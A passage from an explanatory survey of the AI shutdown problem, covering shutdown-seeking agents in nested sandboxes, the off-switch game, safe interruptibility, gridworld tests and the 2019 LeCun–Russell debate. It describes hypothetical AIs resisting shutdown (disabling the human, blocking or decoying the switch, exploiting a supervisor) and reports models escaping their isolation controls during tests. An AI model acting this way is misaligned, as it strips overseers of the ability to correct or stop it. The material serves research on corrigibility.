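*Death and suicide in universal artificial intelligence* (2016) had already described an agent that seeks its own death because every other state brings it a negative reward. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working. The designers therefore have to make shutdown difficult, but not too difficult. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, compare the result to a tripwire, because an AI that becomes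 capable enough to escape human control uses that ability to shut itself down.

Conitzer puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and the inner one is weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI out. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the web, or could talk a person into opening a page, it would use that ability to reach the site first. Shutdown would not depend on people noticing the danger, which Wiener had thought an operator might fail to do, or on their resisting the temptation to keep a profitable system running.

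Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that seeks shutdown might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer lists several other problems. The AI might create more AIs to make sure it stays off, or destroy far more than itself. It might finish the secondary task first, since its training taught it to complete every task. People could also come to depend on it for years before it finds a way to get shut down.

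Conitzer offers an informal proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but only under strong assumptions. The designers must foresee every dangerous ability, and before they build a dangerous system, they must test one that can leave the inner sandbox. That system must press the button immediately, and everyone must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. He presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods.

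### Whether an agent could simply stop when asked

Thorstad thinks that much of this work overlooks the possibility that an AI system might prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop once someone asks. He sees this as an ordinary kind of preference, which his dog also has. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it, but when Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it, and does.

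Thornley's assumptions permit only one of the two versions of this preference, the one in which the request changes what the agent believes. The agent learns that people see a danger, concludes that continuing may end in disaster, and so expects shutdown to turn out better. It still doesn't care whether it manipulates the button, except as a means to an end, so it meets Thornley's conditions. His first theorem then implies that it will try to cause its own shutdown. This technically violates his requirement that an agent not cause the pressing of the button. Thorstad drops that requirement because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

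In the other version, the agent cares about respecting the request. Of two otherwise identical lives, it prefers the one in which someone asks it to stop and it complies over the one in which it blocks the button. This preference violates Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to its own attempts at manipulation, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley considered agents with an aversion to manipulating the button, but he argued that training couldn't give people confidence in this aversion. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead people about its behaviour or build a decoy button. And an aversion that was strong enough in training might be too weak when the agent had much more to gain. These objections are about training and don't follow from the theorem. Thorstad answered that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is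 otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He wrote that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me", to illustrate how far occasional disobedience is from a willingness to cause a catastrophe.

This reply is persuasive for an agent that has already received a clear request. But Thorstad's model begins when a person either makes a request or doesn't, so it leaves out what the agent might do beforehand to prevent a request. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them behind a bush. An agent that cares about people's wishes in general would have a reason not to hide, which an agent that cares only about obeying explicit requests would lack.

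### The price of not caring about length

Thorstad also argues that some proposed solutions sacrifice too much performance, and uses POST as his example. He compares a POST-agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST-agent likewise does its best for each possible length of life, but ignores that its actions can change the length.

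In one of his grids, the game lasts two moves, but the agent can add three more by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent often does this and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses the short game about half the time and tends to collect fewer coins. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one only one, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary agent 100. Cullen and colleagues would still give the neutral agent a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare its coins only with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. According to Thorstad, they acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

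The loss is greatest when an agent has to keep itself running to do its job. A delivery robot that has no preference about how long it operates may not recharge at noon, even if half its parcels are still on board. Its operators could recharge it themselves, but they would then be doing work they bought the robot to do.

Thorstad doesn't test the other proposals in this way. Conitzer expects a different drawback, since an AI that seeks shutdown may waste time trying to get out of the inner sandbox. Hudson's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone sends an update. If designers can train agents to have such goals, they may avoid the loss Thorstad describes.

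## Two proposals of 2016 for machines that accept interruption

Soares and colleagues had doubted that an agent would accept shutdown merely because it was uncertain about its goal. In 2016, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out conditions under which such uncertainty does give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. That same year, two other researchers studied machines that learn by trial and error, and asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a robot without teaching it to avoid interruption.

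### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three options. It can bypass the person in charge and act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

Let *U* be the value of the action to her, and let switching off be worth zero. Without her help, the robot can get the average value of the action, E[*U*], or zero, whichever is higher. If it waits and she always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it benefits her, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from waiting is therefore

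E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This gain is never negative. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and zero, so its average is at least as large as either alternative. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, the gain is greater than zero.

For example, suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. The gain of 3.2 is the average loss that she prevents. The robot waits, even without a rule about respecting the switch, because it can learn from her decision whether the action would do harm.

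The argument works only if her decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning stopped the robot half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to act. The courier agent treats its dispatcher much like lightning or a closed bridge, while the robot in the game treats the human as a source of information about its own objective. Utility indifference could at best make an agent not care about its switch, but this robot would give up as much as 3.2 points to keep the switch working.

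### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 3.2 × *e*, or 6 − 9.2*e*. This is more than 2.8 as long as she errs less than about 35 percent of the time, so she doesn't have to be a very good judge. But that limit falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that its action is good.

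| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

A better-informed robot has less to gain from her judgment because it plans fewer bad actions for her to stop. At a probability of 0.99, the robot no longer gains by waiting for someone who errs once in a hundred decisions. Even a perfect judge adds only 0.08 points, so the robot won't wait if the time it takes to ask her is worth more than that. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results hold only if the robot loses nothing by asking for her feedback.

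Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think a robot should always defer. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, since it knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. They also analysed a person who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

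*σ*² × (her sensitivity) − |*μ*| × (the probability that she overrules it).

Her sensitivity is how much more likely she becomes, on average, to allow the action as its value to her rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The robot does better by waiting when it is uncertain enough, and her choices follow her interests closely enough, to outweigh that loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considered other ways people may be irrational.

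Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that gets imprecise information about what its customers want. Designers could strengthen this robot's reason to wait by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of its information, and the loss from too much uncertainty was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

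They also acknowledged that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about its objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide. In the example, waiting is worth 5.08 if the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot would instead disable the switch and investigate if doing so revealed *U* for certain and reduced its score by less than 0.92. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference therefore depends on where the robot can get its information as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

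### A robot that is confidently wrong

A confident robot stops deferring, and this matters more when its confidence is unjustified. Suppose the robot believes that its action is good with probability 0.99, but the true probability is 0.6, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. The robot expects 9.82 from acting and about 9.40 from waiting, so it acts. The true average is 2.8 for acting and 5.54 for waiting.

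*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines programming errors with this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot pursues a person's goals while learning them from her behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky action's value. One robot in ten has a wrong sign in its program, so it values a −50 outcome at +54.

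The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it to do, because it expects at least 2 points rather than 1. It therefore loses 50 points in 5 percent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Nobody can win more than 2 points in this game, so no instructions from her could make the robot worth using.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Carey then considered a robot whose program forces it to obey the command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works, it does so. Utility indifference prevents this if the detour makes the robot slightly worse off, but not if it brings even a small benefit.

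None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions about the person's preferences. Carey objected that people need an off switch most when that assumption fails. He called the theorem "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers could meet extremely demanding conditions. He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the program had serious errors. He added that the robot should have some small reason to keep the module. He thought such a system was feasible within the CIRL framework but didn't design one.

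The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that a robot may ignore a mistaken shutdown command. Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, saw it as a feature. They suggested a check for robots with a faulty model of what people want. The robot would first obey every order and compare them with its own predictions. If it predicted them badly, it would obey permanently.

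Carey replied that this check can fail too. If a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it will count both as the same action and predict the person's orders perfectly. It will then pass the check and may choose the bad action every time. The two sides seem to have different switches in mind. A car should ignore a toddler who tries to switch it off, but its manufacturer needs a switch that works even when the car is certain that it is driving well.

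### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues showed that a robot may have reason not to defer even if its beliefs are accurate and the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code is worth:

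| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average score is then 1 point. It rises to 1.75 points, the best possible, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

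In this example, the assistant serves the user better when it doesn't always ask, but she then loses the chance to stop legacy code that won't work on her computer. Garber and colleagues conclude that designers must weigh such gains against the need to preserve an AI's incentive to defer.

If the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without any loss. It never needs to ask if it knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. Better information lets the two coordinate more precisely, and the best way to do so may involve fewer questions.

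The assistant could instead tell her what it knows. If it can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. If it can communicate only part of that, this may not be possible. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changed it from always asking to almost never asking. Their result is more worrying for highly capable systems, which may observe far more than they can explain to anyone.

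*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent is guaranteed to shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. People using a complicated system could easily break the second condition by being cautious.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, disputes two other assumptions. The first is that the agent values learning. An agent that maximizes expected utility never expects free information to make it worse off, but an agent that makes decisions in another way might. The second is that the agent is certain to learn people's actual preferences. If it thinks people often press the switch out of habit or panic, it learns much less about what they want from a press.

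### Machines that learn what people want

The off-switch game is part of a wider programme that Stuart Russell set out in *Human Compatible* (2019). Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective. Russell instead wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from people's behaviour. Researchers call the formal version an assistance game. The person and the machine share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains.

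The programme addresses two premises of the basic worry about control. Under it, designers don't have to write down the right objective in advance, and correction helps the machine achieve its objective instead of getting in the way. Garber and colleagues report an argument by Shah and others that assistance games are also better than training on people's ratings of a system's answers, a common method for language models. Such training first learns what people like and then teaches the system to act on it. In an assistance game, one policy does both, so the machine can learn to ask questions when the answers would be useful.

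But Hudson points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that aims at what people want, and building one is a difficult open problem. The machine in Soares and colleagues' example, which would drug people to satisfy them, would learn more and more about the wrong thing. Uncertainty protects people only if the machine considers that it may have misunderstood them in the relevant way.

People may also have no settled preferences for the machine to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers someone who can't compare two options, perhaps because she has several aims or a limited ability to reason. The original game assumes the action has a single value to her and her decision shows whether that value is above or below zero. If she stops the robot because she can't decide, the robot learns much less.

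### How interruptions change what a robot learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong assumed that the designers had already chosen the right reward function and asked how people could interrupt a learning robot without biasing what it learned. The hard part was to keep the robot from learning to avoid interruption. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong had proposed utility indifference six years earlier. Newspapers described their work as Google's "big red button".

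"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for staying inside to sort boxes and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Fetching boxes matters more, so the designers want the robot to go out. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching boxes.

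A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't have this lasting effect. Even after many interruptions, it should learn to behave as if no one would ever interrupt it again. The formal definition compares the value of the best possible behaviour with the value of the behaviour the agent has learned. Both are calculated from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The difference between them must shrink to zero over time. In a weaker version, only the average of this difference over time must shrink to zero.

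The first step towards this is to interrupt the robot by temporarily taking over its choice of action. Suppose people stop the warehouse robot at the doorway. If the robot tries to go out and ends up back inside, it learns that going out works only half the time. If the control system instead makes it choose to turn back, the robot records that it turned back and earned nothing, and what it has learned about going out doesn't change.

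### Why Q-learning works and Sarsa doesn't

How the robot learns still matters with this kind of interruption. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of learning from rewards, both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust an entry using the reward and the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best action available, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

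At the doorway the robot can go on, which is worth 1, or turn back, which is worth 0. The control system makes it turn back half the time. Ignoring occasional random moves and any discount for delay, the two methods estimate the value of walking to the doorway as follows:

- **Q-learning:** the best next action is to go on, so walking to the doorway is worth 1.
- **Sarsa:** the robot goes on half the time and turns back half the time, so walking to the doorway is worth 0.5.

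Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going to the doorway and the Sarsa robot stops going there. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under standard assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When people interrupt the robot, it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the control system forced on it. At the doorway that action would nearly always be to go on, so the estimate rises to 1.

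Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the robot to keep exploring. If people always turned it back at the doorway, it would never find out what was outside. The control system must therefore ignore some presses of the button, although the share it ignores falls towards zero. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets this share at a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. If the constant is 1, the system still ignores about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the share but leaves fewer chances to explore. The guarantee is therefore poorly suited to emergencies, in which every press has to work. They left open whether the share could fall faster.

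*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a way to avoid such a schedule. When people interrupt the robot, a simulation replaces its sensor input, and in the simulation it keeps working and earning reward. This works only if the robot can't distinguish the simulation from the warehouse, and a more capable robot is more likely to detect the difference.

Orseau and Armstrong also extended their result to an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small modifications, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown, and it does show that great ability to learn and plan doesn't necessarily make an agent resist. But no computer could run this agent, and the proof relies on the same method of interruption, so the result is weak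 evidence about how systems that people can build will behave.

### The off-switch test in DeepMind's gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction in one of a series of simple environments. A robot moves around a small grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. In a narrow corridor there is a 50 percent chance that an interruption will hold it in place until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The robot can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the interruption. The detour earns more reward on average, but the designers want the robot to go straight through the corridor and accept the risk.

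They trained two learning systems for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions its current policy takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow is based on Q-learning, and, as the theory predicted, the interruptions didn't affect its behaviour.

Rainbow's result depended on learning from the action the robot actually took when interrupted, not the one it had tried to take. Leike and colleagues had to modify their software to ensure this. They had also left out a standard feature of Rainbow that would have made it learn partly as Sarsa does. Engineers could therefore lose the protection through a change that seems unrelated to shutdown.

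The test gave the robot only one way to avoid interruption, in a grid of at most a hundred cells. Leike and colleagues considered such environments minimal checks, because a system that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting. They warned that passing such tests can't prove that a system is safe.

### An agent that plans around the switch

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls safe interruptibility one subproblem of corrigibility, and it is fairly narrow. A safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones. But an agent can work out that a switch threatens its plans even if no one has ever used it, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

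Orseau and Armstrong prevent this by keeping interruptions outside the task the agent learns about. Hudson objects that their approach therefore doesn't work if the agent's picture of the world includes itself and the shutdown signals. An agent that can read its own code or its operators' messages may have that picture. If it pursues its original reward in the ordinary way, it has a reason to block the signals. If it instead acts as if no one will interrupt it, it won't block them, but it will neglect the switch, as an agent with utility indifference does.

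Thorstad notes that other writers use both proposals of 2016 to argue that the shutdown problem isn't so difficult. The proposals support that view under quite different conditions. In the off-switch game, the robot accepts a stop because it learns from the stop, whereas a safely interruptible robot must learn nothing from it. Learning nothing is right when people stop the robot because of rain, but not when they stop it because its reward function is wrong. Someone would then have to correct the function separately.

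Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether engineers could easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of first estimating the value of each action, and developers now often use them to train language models. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the problem to several agents that learn at the same time. If people keep stopping one robot in a doorway, the robots behind it may learn to use another door, even if nobody has stopped them.

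The result also doesn't cover planned interruptions. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every morning, it shouldn't resist, but it should first put down whatever it is carrying. To do that, it has to plan for the interruption, which a safely interruptible agent doesn't do. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might require a completely different solution.

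## The researchers who doubted the concern, and the 2019 debate

While some researchers looked for ways to make machines accept interruption, others thought the problem hardly existed. In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, argued this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell disputed it in the comments. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summarized both sides and shared some of Russell's concern. A transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange.

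Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured a survival instinct. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, Zador and LeCun expected them to serve whatever goals people gave them.

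Zador and LeCun used other intelligent animals to argue that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and show no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence doesn't provide goals is close to Bostrom's first thesis, but Bostrom found it alarming because a very intelligent machine could then have almost any goal.

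### The coffee robot

The first commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that people who worry about AI don't assume a built-in drive. A machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it makes no money while it is off.

Russell gave a simpler example, in the same kind of model that Turner and colleagues used for their theorems on power-seeking. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance is 1 percent, the agent expects 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. So it presses the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

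Nobody in the thread found a mistake in the calculation, but Zador objected to the set-up, in which pressing the button carries no risk. Real people might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves. If the attack had a 5 percent chance of ending in the robot's destruction, it would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would leave the human alone. But if the robot were capable enough to cut that risk to half a percent, the attack would be worth 0.995, and the robot would go ahead. Zador's objection therefore works best for robots that aren't very capable.

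Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to keep running, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to avoid that too. Zador had given good reasons to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but it would still be out of control if people couldn't reach the switch.

### LeCun's five safeguards

LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He offered five reasons for confidence:

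1. The robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off.
2. Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen.
4. Even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person.
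5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The first point limits how long the robot would resist, but people may need to stop it on the way, for instance because it is about to knock over a child.

The second works for dangers the designers have thought of. If they deduct a point for harming a human, pressing the button is worth 0, so the robot won't do it. But the robot could lock the kitchen door so that the human can't reach the off switch, which is still worth 1. The designers can penalize locking doors too, and then look for the next loophole. Richard Mallah objected in the thread that there are too many such exceptions to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe.

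The third safeguard matters most because it would let people repair the gaps in the second. LeCun expected such repairs to be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can shape people's behaviour only through education and laws. But engineers can make that change only if the machine doesn't stop them, and Soares and colleagues had been unable to find a way to ensure that it wouldn't.

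Bengio questioned using one AI system to control another. LeCun had compared this to a pair of neural networks in which one generates outputs, such as images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the judging networks tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the generator learns, the generator ends up producing a single kind of output. A machine could likewise learn to exploit its supervisor's particular weaknesses.

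### The premise in dispute

In the exchange, Russell said that AI researchers routinely build machines to pursue a fixed objective, such as getting people to click on content, and that this becomes more dangerous as machines become more powerful. LeCun, who saw changing such objectives as ordinary maintenance, answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

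Russell thought the Facebook example proved his point. The company's engineers weren't stupid, he argued, yet they had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Both men were partly right, since Facebook had chosen a bad objective but had also been able to change it. Russell added that Facebook itself pursues profit, so the public can't simply switch the system off.

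LeCun then listed points he thought they might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. It should also be easy to train small changes into the objective, much as parents teach children. He thought they might disagree about the risk of inadvertently building machines that were powerful enough to threaten humanity and had bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives.

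The dispute was now over whether people could lose the ability to correct a powerful machine without anyone intending it. It no longer depended on whether someone must build in a survival drive. LeCun accepted that machines could have instrumental goals, though he thought these would be much weaker than the objectives their designers gave them. With the word "somehow", he pointed to what he saw as a gap in the argument. Omohundro's answer was that the objective itself gives the machine a reason to prevent the change.

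Bengio thought the disagreement might be partly about acceptable risk. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing a machine's values and Russell, given the stakes, was not. Bengio also worried that more intelligent agents would more easily exploit faults in their objectives, and that each fault would do more damage, leaving people little time to react. But he thought it reasonable to hope that researchers would learn to handle the problem.

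Alex Turner, who later published the theorems on power-seeking, wrote on his website TurnTrout that "confusion hangs thick in the air" in the debate. He thought the participants should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best strategy, or that training teaches it to seek power. Russell's example of an agent that seeks power and Zador's example of elephants, which are intelligent but lack the urge, show that both are possible, but not how often engineers would produce either one.

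LeCun also argued that the discussion was too early. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. It therefore had "no way to spontaneously deviate" from its original behaviour. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the participants were arguing about "the sex of angels". Russell replied that people don't need to know how a future system will pursue its objective to see that pursuing the wrong one more effectively would be a problem.

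LeCun's description fitted most systems of 2019, but not the agents that companies use now. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in July 2026, during internal tests, the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. The models deviated from their assigned tasks, but this doesn't establish that people could permanently lose the ability to correct such models.

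LeCun has remained one of the firmest doubters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) contrasts his view that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent. Bengio has moved towards a more radical remedy. According to an article quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he proposed at a summit in Delhi in 2026 AI systems that make predictions without any goal, because goals might bias them in dangerous ways. This would avoid the coffee robot's problem by removing the goal that causes it, but people may still prefer systems with goals for carrying out tasks.

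### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had made a different case for waiting. In February 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that people may have to deal with it in hundreds of years, but that it isn't productive to work on it now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

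Ng saw no realistic path to dangerous AI from the software he was building, though he did not claim it was impossible. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was machine translation. The best systems had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. By this argument, people must learn in some very different way, and researchers cannot usefully work on making dangerous AI safe until they know how it will work.

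The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered the objection about timing. It argued that making smarter-than-human systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, so the work should start early even if such systems were a long way off. Its two authors expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. Suppose the safety work takes 30 years. Researchers could then wait ten years to start if the systems were 40 years away, but would already be ten years late if the systems were only 20 years away.

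Ng's real objection was that early research is useless, and this reply doesn't answer it. The 2016 and 2017 work on interruption is some evidence against his view, because researchers could test it on existing systems without knowing how a human-level machine would work.

Ng's timescale has held up less well than his point about usefulness. He spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years before AI might turn evil. METR's time horizon has since grown from minutes to many hours within about three years, in systems that are still neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. That growth makes a wait of centuries hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that dangerous machines are near. Ng also tended to describe the danger as sentient or evil machines. In Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said he saw no clear path to sentience, but Russell's coffee robot example doesn't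 depend on the robot being sentient.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that AAAI sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied. Fellows had made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of the term as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in practically every field.

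| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable future and, on that reading, 92.5 percent of the respondents didn't expect superintelligence that soon. He published the result in September under a headline that said experts don't consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

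Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that the survey hadn't asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell, a prominent voice among those worried, had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

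They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which asked about consequences. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This survey doesn't measure the disputed risk precisely either, because "bad" covers far more than loss of control, but it comes closer than a question about dates.

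Etzioni responded that statements about the risk should be based on data, and that his article had offered unique data. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that time would tell on the remaining disagreements.

The fellows' predictions have barely been tested so far. None of the fellows who answered expected superintelligence within ten years, and those ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that fits Bostrom's definition. The 25-year mark is in 2041. The survey was reasonable evidence that AI scientists didn't expect superintelligence soon, though 113 of the fellows never answered. It provided no evidence about whether people could control superintelligence.

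Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy was a better argument than his survey. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI* (2015) quotes his view that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He was right to separate the two, since a program can be very good at answering questions without being able to act on its own. But companies have deliberately added autonomy in the years after, because a system that can send emails, browse the web and run code is more useful than one that can only give advice.

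### Brakes, seat belts and jetliners

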